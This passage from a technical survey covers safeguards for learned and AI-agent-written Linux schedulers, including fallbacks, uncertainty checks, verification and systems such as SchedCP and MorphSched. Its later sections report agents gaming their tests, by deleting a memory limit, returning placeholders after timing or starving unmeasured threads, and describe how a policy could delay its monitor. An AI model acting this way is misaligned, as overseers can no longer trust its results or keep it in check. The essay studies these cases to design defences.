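A customer could have a good reason to trigger the fallback deliberately. UFS, the database scheduler that favours short transactions, gave analytical jobs less throughput than they had under EEVDF. Suppose those jobs belonged to a different customer from the transactions, and a guardrail replaced UFS whenever transactions became too slow. The customer running the analytical jobs could saturate the machine's memory bandwidth, which would slow the transactions under any scheduler. The kernel would then evict UFS and return to EEVDF, giving the analytical jobs more processor time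 and slowing the transactions further.

An attacker may need little extra traffic to exceed a percentage limit. Suppose LinnOS submits 1,000 reads a second with a false-submit rate of 2 per cent. If a hostile program can issue reads that the model gets wrong half the time, adding 67 of them a second (less than 7 per cent more traffic) would push the overall rate above the 5 per cent limit and turn the model off for everyone.

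Applications can manipulate a monitor even more easily if it relies on performance figures they report themselves. The web service's latency is the best evidence that it is confined to one processor, but the kernel cannot verify the latency it reports. A service that prefers the default scheduler could trigger the fallback by falsely reporting that its requests are slow.

Operators can make such attacks harder. Measuring each customer separately makes it easier to find the source of the trouble, and sub-schedulers could confine the fallback to one customer's tasks. A comparison group helps because an attack that slows both groups equally does not change the difference between them. An attacker running only on the canary machines would still succeed, however. An operator could also cap evictions per day, but then an attacker could trigger them all early and leave the machine with no automatic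 fallback when the policy really fails.

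## Can bad allocation be prevented before it happens?

A monitor that measures latency or fairness can react only after some requests have been slow. Researchers have tried two ways of acting earlier. One is to estimate how reliable the learned policy is before using its decision, and to use a default policy instead if the estimated reliability is low. The other is to prove that the learned policy cannot make certain bad decisions. Most of the evidence comes from networks, storage and clusters rather than processor scheduling.

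### Handing over when the model is unsure

Learned policies often fail when conditions differ from their training data. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the name online safety assurance to the task of detecting this while the system runs and switching to a default. They compared three signals of uncertainty:

- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A novelty detector learns the region that contains most of the training data and flags anything outside it.
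- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of the policy train on the same data from different random starting points. The signal is how much their choices differ.
- **Disagreement about value.** Five networks predict how much reward the policy will earn from the present state, and the signal is how much their predictions differ.

Rotman and colleagues used video streaming as the test. A player downloads a video in chunks of about four seconds and picks one of six quality levels for each. The score rises with quality and falls with pauses and sudden changes in quality. The learned policy was Pensieve, a neural network, and the default was a simple rule based on how much video the player has buffered. They used six sets of network conditions, two recorded on mobile networks and four generated. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave six combinations where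 the training and test conditions came from the same set and 30 where they didn't.

In familiar conditions, Pensieve always beat the default. The versions with a safeguard scored between the two, so they lost some of the benefit of learning. In unfamiliar conditions, Pensieve usually did worse than the default and sometimes worse than choosing quality levels at random. All three signals improved Pensieve's mean, median and worst scores.

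The novelty detector had the best mean and worst-case scores, while disagreement about value had the highest single score. Disagreement about actions did worst, with a mean below that of random choice. Rotman and colleagues suspect that the five copies learned different but equally good policies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. Because the researchers had tuned the signals to perform equally well in those conditions, they had to set a loose threshold for action disagreement, which then missed real trouble. A scheduler could have the same problem, because five good policies might each send a task to a different idle processor.

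The paper calls these findings preliminary and tests only one learned policy. Each novelty check took about 0.5 milliseconds, and each disagreement check took 3 or 4 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for a video player that makes a decision every few seconds, but a scheduler has only microseconds to decide.

### A framework for computer systems

*When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to three tasks with very different time limits and estimated uncertainty in three ways.

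A Bayesian neural network produces a distribution instead of a single prediction, and the spread of the distribution is the uncertainty.

Conformal prediction works with an existing model. It keeps a set of past cases for which the model's errors are known. For a new input, it gives more weight to errors from similar cases and finds the 90th percentile of the weighted errors, q. A prediction of y then becomes a range from y − q to y + q, and a wide range means high uncertainty.

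The distance method measures how far an input lies from the centre of the training data.

| Task | Time available | Estimator chosen | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the memory bandwidth a new server will need | Minutes | Bayesian network | Set by the designer, in gigabytes per second | A simulator or the designer's judgement |
| Allocate processors to the parts of a web application | Milliseconds | Conformal prediction | Uncertainty above 15% of the prediction | A rule based on processor use |
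| Choose a drive for each storage request | Microseconds | Distance | Further out than 90% of the training data | Send the request to both drives |

**Server design.** Six ordinary models trained on four types of Google server had average errors of 6.6 to 8.5 per cent on those types, but 56 to 94 per cent on a fifth type, Amber. The Bayesian network also had a large error on Amber, 48 per cent, but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes per second. When Gohil and colleagues trained it on only two types, it predicted two others with errors of about 12 per cent and low uncertainty, while its uncertainty for Amber was again high. Its uncertainty therefore distinguished new server types it could predict well from one it could not, though Amber was the only example of the second kind.

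**Processor allocation.** This task is the closest to scheduling. Every second, a learned controller called Sinan sets how much processor time each part of an application gets. It was trained on data from a small social network with up to 150 users. Within that range it almost never missed its latency target, but it missed the target 5 per cent of the time with 200 users and more than 22 per cent with 450. With more users, each request for a home page returned more posts and took longer, which the model had not been trained to predict.

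The fallback rule raises or lowers the allocation by 10 or 30 per cent, depending on how busy the processors are. It runs alongside Sinan's model, so falling back adds no delay. When conformal prediction decided when to use the rule, missed targets fell by 2 to 11 per cent (presumably percentage points), with similar processor time. A Bayesian network reduced them by 4 to 16 per cent, but it had to replace Sinan's model, and it took 760 megabytes of memory and nearly all of a processor's time.

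A more cautious version of the rule missed the fewest targets but allocated up to three times as much processor time, so a default that is safe for users can still misallocate resources.

**Storage.** Heimdall, a learned controller unrelated to the BPF tool of the same name, steers requests away from slow drives much as LinnOS does. The results below compare it with two versions that hedge every uncertain request by sending it to both drives at once. Euclidean distance is straight-line distance, while Mahalanobis distance accounts for how the inputs normally vary together.

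| Distance used | Requests flagged as uncertain | Change in mean latency | Change in 99.9th percentile latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 5.2% | −12% | −56% |
| Mahalanobis | 17.3% | −18% | −57% |

Flagging 5 per cent of requests at random would catch only about one slow request in 20 and barely change the latency of the slowest 0.1 per cent. The Euclidean check must therefore have picked out many of the requests that were going to be slow. This is good evidence for the method on storage, where sending a duplicate request adds little work, but a scheduler can't run the same task on two processors and keep the faster result.

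### What the check costs a scheduler

The distance check took about 7 microseconds per storage request, compared with 238 microseconds for a Bayesian network and about 500 for conformal prediction with 1,000 past cases. Conformal prediction was faster with only 100 past cases, but it flagged 99.84 per cent of requests.

If a processor makes 1,000 scheduling decisions a second, a 7-microsecond check on each would use 0.7 per cent of its time. At 10,000 decisions a second, the checks would use 7 per cent, which could cancel the benefit of a better policy. Any of the three methods would be fast enough for a tuner that adjusts a scheduler's parameters every few seconds.

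Under the 90 per cent rule, a tenth of the training data counts as uncertain, so the default would make about one decision in ten even if conditions had not changed since training. Gohil and colleagues found that loosening the threshold for Sinan led to fewer fallbacks but more missed targets under heavy load.

It is also awkward in Linux to hand a single decision to the default scheduler, EEVDF. A sched_ext policy could use the kernel's built-in choice of processor when a task wakes, but it cannot call on EEVDF for one decision about a task EEVDF does not manage. The check would also have to run outside the untrusted policy, or a faulty policy could skip it.

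### Why a confident model can be wrong

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes getting machine-learning systems to "know what they don't know" as an open research problem. One method, conformal prediction, gives a range for each prediction, typically with a guarantee that about 90 per cent of true values will fall inside it. But the guarantee assumes that new cases resemble past ones, and that assumption fails when the workload shifts.

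Giving more weight to similar cases does not always help, because the weights are relative. Gohil and colleagues' formula gives a case at distance d a weight of e^(−d). Suppose the closest of 3,850 past cases is 100 units away and all the others are at least 112 away. The closest case then carries about 98 per cent of the total weight. If the model's error on that case was 2 milliseconds, the new range extends only 2 milliseconds either side of the prediction, even though nothing in the data resembles the new input. A separate limit on distance would detect such an input.

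A policy can also allocate badly on a familiar input. If the hypothetical web server's policy were trained on batch throughput alone, five copies of it could all learn to confine the web service to processor 0. None of the three signals would rise in response to this faulty objective, because the copies would agree with one another, their reward predictions would be accurate, and the workload would be familiar from training.

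The policy may also lack the information it needs. Its input does not include requests waiting inside the web service, so a harmless moment and a growing backlog can produce the same input. If both situations were common in training, that input is familiar in either case.

Unlike guardrails, the framework from Gohil and colleagues does not need anyone to specify good behaviour, which they count as an advantage. This makes it easier to adopt, but also unable to detect a policy that reliably does the wrong thing. For most generated schedulers, only a check for unfamiliar inputs would still apply, because an ordinary program gives no estimate of its own uncertainty.

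### Proving that no processor stays idle

A proof can rule out a misallocation on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs if the misallocation can be defined precisely. The clearest candidate for such a proof is work conservation, defined here as the rule that no processor may be idle while another has two or more ready threads.

One way to satisfy it is to let a processor take a thread from any processor that has at least two more threads than it does. To prove that this works, square the number of threads on each processor and add up the squares. If the processor taking a thread has a threads and the other has b, the move changes the total by

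(a + 1)² + (b − 1)² − a² − b² = 2(a − b) + 2

This is −2 or less, because b is at least a + 2. The total cannot fall below zero, so the moves must eventually end. They cannot end while one processor is idle and another has two threads, because the rule would still allow a move.

For example, suppose the batch job on the hypothetical server has finished and all 16 web threads are ready on processor 0. The total is 16² = 256. It would be 32 with two threads on each of the eight processors, so at most 112 moves can take place, although 14 are enough.

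This is harder when all the processors do it at once. Locking every queue would be slow, so a processor reads the queue lengths without locks and then locks only the two queues involved. By then another processor may have taken the thread, so the first must check the rule again and may get nothing. If no threads start or stop in the meantime, an attempt can fail only because another processor's move succeeded. Each successful move can cause at most one attempt by each of the other processors to fail, so the failures must end as well.

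On a real machine, threads do start and stop during balancing. When a thread wakes on a busy processor, even a perfect scheduler briefly leaves another processor idle. The proof therefore needs a weaker property that allows for these moments and exempts threads restricted to certain processors.

*Towards Proving Optimistic Multicore Schedulers* (2017) presents a scheduler with a proof of work conservation, and describes the work as the first effort to prove a performance property of an operating system. Proving the same property for Linux's scheduler would be much harder. Gouicem notes in *Let's Build Provable Multicore Schedulers!* (2017) that one of the Linux scheduler's main files grew from about 600 lines to 5,000 in ten years.

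*Ipanema* (Gouicem, Sopena and colleagues, 2019) instead offers a small language for writing safe multicore schedulers. The language leaves out most of the detail that makes kernel code hard to analyse. Theorem provers check the policy, and a compiler turns it into C code for the kernel. The project proves a relaxed property, concurrent work conservation, designed for systems where many scheduling events happen at once.

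These schedulers are hand-written, but a learned model could choose which eligible processor gives up a thread, perhaps to keep threads close to their cached data. The proof above does not depend on that choice, so it would still hold as long as the model always chose one of the eligible processors.

However, a work-conserving policy can still allocate processors badly. The policy that confines the web service to processor 0 is work-conserving as long as the batch job keeps the other seven processors busy. A policy that gives one of eight busy tasks 0.02 per cent of a processor is also work-conserving.

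### Training a network with a verifier

A neural network has no written rules to verify, but a verifier can calculate limits on its output. In *C3*, Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) used such limits to train a network congestion controller. *C3* is the preprint of Canopy, which the LDOS team's ACM SIGOPS article lists as a EuroSys 2026 paper. The article also lists Galileo, which is similar work on microservices.

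A congestion controller sets the window, the amount of data that a sender may have in transit. Packets queue and delays grow if the window is too large, while part of the link goes unused if it is too small. Yang and colleagues started from Orca, in which the standard algorithm TCP Cubic computes a window and a neural network multiplies it by a factor between 1/4 and 4. In one test, Cubic computed a window of more than 100, but the neural network repeatedly cut it to below 50, which left much of the link unused.

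They trained separate controllers for two properties:

- **Sensible direction.** If recent delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, the window must not grow. If they have all been in the bottom quarter, it must not shrink.
- **Robustness.** An error of up to 5 per cent in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1 per cent.

To check a property, the verifier feeds a range of delays through the network at once. For example, a toy network might take two recent delays, x₁ and x₂, and output a = 0.3x₁ − 0.6x₂. The new window is Cubic's proposal multiplied by 2^(2a). If both delays are between 0.75 and 1, then a is between −0.375 and −0.15, so when Cubic proposes 100 packets, the new window is between about 59 and 81. If the present window is 90, the verifier has proved for this step that the window cannot grow. If the present window is 70, the proof fails because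 part of the range is above 70.

A bare failure gives the network little to learn from, so the verifier also reports what fraction of the possible outputs would be acceptable. In the second case, that is the part of the range from 59 to 70, or about half. The training then maximises

0.75 × (usual reward) + 0.25 × (verifier's score).

Yang and colleagues tested the controllers on 18 artificial and 4 recorded patterns of changing bandwidth. At each step, they checked whether the property held for the whole range of delays.

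| Property | Steps proved, C3 | Compared with Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window does not grow when delays are long | 50–66% | 2.2–3.6 times as many |
| Window does not shrink when delays are short | 62–71% | 1.8–6.5 times as many |
| Small errors have little effect | 44–70% | Orca below 5% |

This is a large improvement, but the verifier still does not prove the property at 29 to 56 per cent of steps. Some of these steps may be safe anyway, because the verifier's ranges are wider than the true ones.

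The training did not noticeably harm performance. The controller trained with the first property used a share of the bandwidth comparable to Orca's, and its 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7 to 38 per cent lower on links with small buffers and 29 to 78 per cent lower on links with large ones. The main drawback is the extra computation during training, since the verifier has to run at every step. The finished network is the same size as Orca's.

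The proof assumes very little about the network because it covers only a single decision, in which the recent delays vary and every other input stays at its measured value. It does not model how the link responds, so it cannot show that a series of sensible changes to the window will leave the link well used.

A similar property for a scheduler would forbid sending a waking thread to a processor whose queue has been long for some time while another permitted processor's queue has been short. This would prevent the placements that crowd the web service onto processor 0, even if the policy had trained on the wrong objective.

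### What each method has to assume

| Method | What it assumes | What it can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback when uncertain | Errors come with high uncertainty, and the default does better in those cases | Bad decisions in conditions the policy has not learned | Confident mistakes and wrong objectives |
| Proof of work conservation | The model of the scheduler matches the real code | Processors left idle for long while threads wait | Unfair shares and poor placement on busy processors |
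| Training with a verifier | Someone has stated the right property for a single decision | Some violations of that property | Steps without a proof, and harm that builds up over many decisions |

Uncertainty estimation is the easiest of these methods to add to an existing model, and it doesn't require a definition of good allocation. Gohil and colleagues object that verification works only for small networks and requires specifications that are hard to write. Both objections are fair, but a scheduler's network has to be small to run in microseconds, and verifying a few simple properties would exclude some of the worst allocations.

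The two approaches could also be combined. A system could attempt the proof before each decision and use the default whenever the proof failed, so the fallback would depend on a definite property rather than on the model's confidence. If the system tried to prove Yang and colleagues' first property, the default would take over at roughly 30 to 50 per cent of steps. The proof would also have to finish in the time available for the decision, which is much harder for a scheduler than for a tuner.

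## What changes when an AI agent writes and revises the policy?

A proof or an uncertainty estimate applies to one version of a policy. An AI agent, a program in which a language model plans its own steps and uses software tools, can produce a new version every few minutes. It usually works in a loop:

1. Profile the workload under the default scheduler.
2. Write a scheduler.
3. Compile it and submit it to the kernel's verifier.
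4. Load it.
5. Measure how the workload performs.
6. Give the errors or measurements to the model and go back to step 2.

The agent writes each new version of the policy in response to the checks the previous version failed, so over many rounds it adapts to the checks as well as to the workload.

### An agent without safeguards

The 33-minute, $6 scheduler mentioned earlier came from a bare version of this loop. *Towards Agentic OS* describes an experiment in which Claude Code, a coding agent, started with an empty folder, full permissions and an instruction to write a first-in, first-out scheduler in BPF. The agent succeeded in one of three attempts. One failure produced only pseudocode, and the other produced a tool that only records scheduling events. The successful attempt took 221 model calls and more than 15 rounds of revision, for a program that an expert would typically write in five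 minutes. The agent also needed root access, the highest level of privilege on a Linux machine, and could have crashed the machine while testing.

Three attempts with a 2025 model say little about how often agents succeed now. The problem of root access doesn't depend on the model's skill, though, and the researchers designed a system called SchedCP partly to remove it. SchedCP supplies the agent with performance data and a library of existing schedulers, and an "execution verifier" tests whatever the agent submits in three stages:

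1. The kernel's own verifier checks memory safety and termination.
2. A static analysis written for schedulers looks for starvation and unfairness in the code.
3. A small virtual machine runs the scheduler to test its correctness and performance.

The agent never loads a scheduler itself. A scheduler that passes verification receives a signed deployment token, and SchedCP then tries it in a canary deployment. A circuit breaker restores the old scheduler if performance gets worse.

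The evaluation covers much less than the design:

| Part of SchedCP | Result in the evaluation |
|---|---|
| Choosing and configuring existing schedulers | Compiling Linux ran 1.79 times as fast as under EEVDF. On a scheduling benchmark, p99 latency was 2.11 times better. |
| Writing new schedulers | Average latency fell 20 per cent on eight batch workloads |
| Static analysis for starvation and unfairness | None |
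| Tests in a virtual machine | None on what they catch |
| Deployment tokens and automatic reversal | None |

The researchers ran each case three times. The largest gains came from schedulers that engineers had written. For compilation, the agent first picked `scx_rusty` and then got better results with `scx_layered`. On the scheduling benchmark, its first choice did badly, and it found a better one after three rounds of feedback.

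The new schedulers handled batches of 39 short tasks and one long one, and the agent proposed starting the long task first. Suppose the short tasks take 1 second each, the long one takes 5, and eight processors run each task to completion. The batch then takes 9 seconds if the long task starts last, but 6 if it starts first. Each scheduler took about 2.5 minutes and 45 cents to generate, roughly a thirteenth of the time and cost of the successful unaided attempt.

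The static analysis needs testing most, because whether a policy starves a task often depends on the load as well as the code. Strict priority in the database scheduler UFS is one example.

### How MorphSched generates a scheduler

Zhang and colleagues tested generated schedulers far more widely with their system, MorphSched. The system first measures the workload under EEVDF. The model then writes a plan in a structured notation, such as "when Redis becomes ready to run, put it in the priority queue", followed by a list of the data that the scheduler's two halves will share. After MorphSched freezes that list, separate calls to the model write the half that runs in the kernel and the half that runs as an ordinary program.

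MorphSched handles invalid code and poor plans separately. If the compiler or verifier rejects a program, a repair process returns to an earlier version and shows the model which fixes have already failed. This is meant to stop the model from accumulating redundant checks that satisfy the verifier but slow every scheduling decision. If a program runs but performs poorly, the model revises the plan or combines it with parts of earlier plans.

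In a selection of about 24 cases, this process took 69 rounds in total. MorphSched accepted the scheduler in 24 of those rounds. The other rounds failed more often because a working scheduler missed its target (33 rounds) than because compilation or verification failed (12 rounds).

### The acceptance rule

To prevent the background starvation that Zhang and colleagues warn about, MorphSched sets two conditions, one for the program it is trying to speed up (the foreground) and one for the work beside it (the background). For a service with a latency target, it calculates two shortfalls:

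V_fg = max(0, (p99 latency − target) / target)

V_be = max(0, ρ − background throughput / background throughput under EEVDF)

Here ρ is the fraction of background throughput that the scheduler must preserve. MorphSched accepts a scheduler only if both shortfalls are zero. During the search, it also ranks candidates by a score that penalizes shortfalls heavily and rewards total throughput slightly, so the model can still work from a candidate that narrowly fails.

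The published plan for Redis sets ρ at 0.85. Applied to the hypothetical web server, with a latency target of 16 milliseconds, the rule would work like this:

| Web p99 latency | Batch throughput kept | V_fg | V_be | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 ms | 60% | 0 | 0.25 | Rejected |
| 15 ms | 85% | 0 | 0 | Accepted |
| 18 ms | 100% | 0.125 | 0 | Rejected |

The first candidate has by far the best latency and would have been chosen if latency were the only criterion. The second reduces the batch job's throughput by 15 per cent, so a 10-hour job now takes about 11 hours 46 minutes. The rule's designer decided that this delay was acceptable. If the batch job belonged to another customer, ρ might have to be 1.

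The rule also measures only the background job's total throughput, so a policy can nearly starve one thread and still pass. Suppose a policy runs one of the eight batch threads for only a few milliseconds every 25 seconds, which is often enough to avoid triggering the watchdog. If the other seven run as before, the job keeps about 87.5 per cent of its throughput and the scheduler passes. If they also use the neglected thread's time, the total hardly falls. The rule does not cover programs outside the foreground and the measured background, such as a nightly backup.

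### What the 120 configurations showed

Zhang and colleagues tested MorphSched on one physical machine and four virtual ones. They ran four programs on each machine, alone and alongside each of five kinds of background work, for a total of 120 configurations. MorphSched wrote a scheduler for each configuration, and the results are means of three runs. The chosen measure improved in all 120, by 26.5 per cent on average and 87.3 per cent at most.

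| Program | Measure | Mean gain over EEVDF | Background throughput kept beside a processor-heavy job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis (database) | p99 latency | 32.2% | 98.1% |
| memcached (cache) | p99 latency | 30.4% | 116.3% |
| Nginx (web server) | p99 latency | 26.9% | 89.9% |
| Sysbench (calculation) | Throughput | 16.3% | 100.9% |

Average latency worsened by up to 8.7 per cent in 9 of the 90 configurations that involved a service, even though p99 latency improved in all of them.

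The last column is encouraging, since the gains evidently did not come from starving the processor-heavy job. But Zhang and colleagues give no such figures for the other four kinds of background work, which strained memory, strained caches, compressed files and compiled Linux. Averages can also hide variation. In one detailed example, Redis ran beside the processor-heavy job, and its p99 latency fell from 14.1 to 10.9 milliseconds. The job kept 89.2 per cent of its throughput, which is well below the 98.1 per cent in the table but above the 85 per cent limit.

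EEVDF was sometimes a weak baseline. In a separate comparison, also with Redis beside a processor-heavy job, two hand-written sched_ext schedulers had lower p99 latency than MorphSched's scheduler. But with Sysbench beside a Linux compilation, MorphSched's scheduler completed 3,706 units of work, compared with 3,357 for EEVDF and between 1,802 and 2,218 for five hand-written schedulers.

Zhang and colleagues report no instability during the benchmarks and made no manual corrections to the generated code. This is good evidence that a model can write working schedulers for a known pair of programs, but weak evidence about longer use with many programs at once. Zhang and colleagues call for longer stress tests, stronger analysis and guardrails before anyone uses generated schedulers in production.

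### Choosing from prepared policies

An agent has less room for error if it can only choose among schedulers that people prepared in advance. It still needs to compare them on the same work, which a single machine cannot do. *pMVX* (Singh, Federmeyer and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison by running copies of a workload on isolated operating systems with identical virtual hardware, each under a different scheduler. A database records which scheduler did best for each pattern of processor, memory, storage and network activity. The production machine looks up the pattern closest to its own activity and switches to the matching scheduler, with a minimum time between switches.

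In preliminary tests, performance improved by 20 to 30 per cent on scheduling-sensitive workloads and matched ordinary Linux on others. Singh and colleagues leave rollback and safety mechanisms as open problems. The lookup needs a safeguard, because there is always a closest pattern, even if it barely resembles the current workload. The lookup also compares patterns by their proportions rather than their size, so a lightly loaded machine and an overloaded one might look alike.

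*AKTS* (Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh, 2026) restricts the agent even further. The kernel verifies a small library of policies when the scheduler loads, and the agent can then only write a number that selects one. Applying a choice takes 920 nanoseconds. If the number matches no policy, the kernel uses sched_ext's built-in choice of processor. In a test that deliberately selected an empty slot, all 60,217 calls used this default without a crash.

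When Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh asked a small language model to choose between policies 0 and 1, 16 of its 48 answers were invalid, including "0.3". A stronger prompt made the answers valid but no more useful. Models of three sizes each gave the same answer whether load was high or low, so they were right half the time. The mechanism makes an invalid answer harmless, but a valid wrong answer still activates the wrong policy. Khodabandehlou and Alizadeh have designed a guard in the kernel to undo bad choices but have not built it.

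They measured how much switching helped on a server that ran a language model alongside batch work. Time to first token is how long a user waits for the model's answer to begin.

| | Latency policy | Throughput policy | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to first token during a burst | 226 ms | 358 ms | 229 ms |
| Batch work completed, relative to the throughput policy | 91% | 100% | 97% |

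The switching in this test was perfect because the experimenters knew when each burst would come. The last column therefore shows the best result an agent could achieve, and the small models in the other experiment would have been no better than a fixed policy.

Restricting the search also limits the gains. *Vulcan* (2025) examines generated rules for choosing which items a cache should discard. When the search was tightly restricted, none of the programs broke a safety rule, but the best variant of a standard method reduced cache misses by 0.05 to 7.76 per cent, compared with 0.04 to 7.53 per cent for the standard method itself.

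### When the test becomes the target

An agent that revises a policy many times can find flaws in the test that a single attempt would probably miss. This has already happened in automated research on computer systems. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025) describes evolutionary searches in which language models rewrote programs to raise a score:

- One program had to spread the components of a large AI model evenly over several processors. It scored well by giving zero weight to 97 per cent of the components.
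- Another had to work within a memory limit. It deleted the variable that held the limit, caught the resulting error and carried on.
- A third had to copy data between clouds cheaply. It cut costs by 90 per cent by leaving out some of the data.

Similar things happen when agents write programs for graphics processors. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only during the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), the test reused its inputs, so a program could return stored answers from the first round.

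Review beforehand does not catch every exploit. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving algorithms. In one case, the system created a new kind of list and redefined what its length meant. Exploits remained common even though a second model had checked each experiment for known loopholes. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that exploits can also spread, because a search derives new programs from the highest-scoring ones.

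The closest case for a processor scheduler is an agent-written policy that Sysman and colleagues found. It improved its batch score by nearly stopping threads that the score did not count. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) lists schedulers among the problems best suited to automated search because a scheduler is self-contained code. But it also says automated search needs tests that reliably show which of two solutions is better. Which of two schedulers is better depends on how much each task's progress matters to the owner.

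An AI agent can fit a policy too closely to its test without cheating. MorphSched's scheduler for Redis gives priority to tasks that match `redis-server` and holds back those that match `stress-ng`, the benchmark program that supplied the background load. On a production machine, a data-analysis job would not match `stress-ng`, so the scheduler would never hold it back, and the measured gain might disappear.

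Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates the gain. If 20 schedulers are all as fast as EEVDF and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, the best will appear about 9 per cent faster on average. MorphSched needed only about three rounds per case, so this can't account for much of its 26.5 per cent gain. But an agent that revises a scheduler every day would soon make enough attempts for the effect to matter.

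*SpecBench* (2026) suggests a practical way to detect both problems. It compares a public score, which the agent can see, with a private one, and counts a revision as exploitation if only the public score improves. For a scheduler, the private test could use a different background program and load, and include several tasks the public test does not measure. The private test must give the agent little or no feedback, or the agent will gradually fit its revisions to that test too.

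### Limits and monitors the agent cannot edit

Two of the exploits in *Let the Barbarians In* depended on the model being able to rewrite a whole file, including code it should not have been allowed to change. When the search could edit only a marked section, it could not change the memory limit. Instructing the model not to cheat is weaker protection than restricting what it can edit. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) uses such instructions but relies on code inspection and isolation for enforcement. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timer and accuracy test in separate processes that the generated program cannot reach.

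A scheduler makes this separation harder because it decides when other processes run. If the monitor and the program that sends the test requests are ordinary tasks on the same machine, a bad policy can delay them. In the earlier queue example, average latency was 10 milliseconds with 900 requests a second and 5 with 800. A policy that slowed the sender by 11 per cent would halve the latency without serving any request faster. The sender and the monitor should run on another machine, or at least outside the policy's control, and the test should record how many requests arrived.

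The agent should not set its own limits either. A sched_ext policy's watchdog limit is set in the policy itself, so an agent that writes the whole policy can always set it to the 30-second maximum. A trusted program could overwrite that setting before loading the policy. SchedCP has a similar weakness in its library of schedulers, because one agent updates the performance records that another later uses to choose a policy. Those figures should come directly from the monitor.

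People will still have to revise the limits because, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, a changing policy can move outside the conditions in which a fixed test is reliable. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) sensibly accepts that the agent's reasoning may be unpredictable, but requires the code that enforces limits and keeps records to be deterministic and separate from that reasoning.

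### A fixed baseline

Suppose an agent revises the web server's policy once a day, and the test accepts any version that keeps at least 98 per cent of the previous version's batch throughput. Each loss is small enough to be mistaken for noise. If every version loses the full 2 per cent, every version passes the test, but the batch job has 82 per cent of its original throughput after 10 days and less than half after 35.

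Comparing every version with EEVDF prevents this. If the test required at least 85 per cent of EEVDF's throughput, it would reject the ninth revision, which would reach only 83 per cent. The loss also becomes easier to detect as it grows. MorphSched already uses EEVDF as its baseline. SchedCP's circuit breaker reacts when performance "degrades", but the paper does not specify the baseline.

The operator's software should measure EEVDF again for each comparison and choose when to do so. An agent that controlled the timing could have EEVDF measured while the machine was busy with other work, which would make almost any policy look good by comparison.

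### No privilege to load policies

If an agent can load a scheduler directly, it can skip every check except the kernel's own. Generated code can easily end up with this power. In MorphSched, one of the four files the model writes is part of the loader. The kernel's verifier examines only the BPF code. The loader runs with the privileges needed to load a scheduler, and no verifier limits what else it does with them.

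It would be safer for the agent to hand over only the BPF code and its settings. A small trusted loader, the same for every policy, would check that this exact code had passed the tests and then load it. SchedCP's signed tokens could work this way if the signature covers the whole program, so that changing any line makes the token invalid.

The sandbox governs only scheduling decisions. Agents also manage files, processes, memory and network connections, as *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) describes, and those need separate restrictions.

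### A retry budget

A test that is adequate for one policy can be too weak for a long series of them. If it wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad policies and an agent keeps submitting bad ones, one is likely to pass eventually.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one bad scheduler passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

SchedCP takes 2.5 minutes per scheduler, so 20 attempts take 50 minutes. The table's figures hold only if the attempts are independent. An agent that learns from each rejection may get a policy accepted sooner.

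sched_ext keeps no record of the policies it has evicted. An operator could ban the exact program, but the ban would not cover a revision, even one that only renamed a variable. If an agent took 2.5 minutes to write each revision of the scheduler that runs nothing, and each revision stalled the hypothetical server for 30 seconds, the server would be stalled for a sixth of the time.

A slightly altered policy may also be harder to catch than the original. The kernel logs which task stalled and how long it waited, and MorphSched passes runtime failures of this kind back to the model for repair. The model should give the task a proper share of CPU time, but running it for 5 milliseconds every 25 seconds would also make the error disappear. The task would still get too little CPU time, and the kernel would no longer detect the problem. No published experiment appears to have tested how often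 agents make this kind of repair.

The budget should therefore count failures for each agent and machine, whatever the code looks like. It could allow many attempts in a virtual machine, a few submissions to the private test, and perhaps two evictions a day in production, which would limit the hypothetical server to a minute of stalls a day. Once the agent has used up its evictions, the machine would stay on EEVDF until a person had read the debug dump. Some evictions are mistaken, so this rule will sometimes delay a good policy too.
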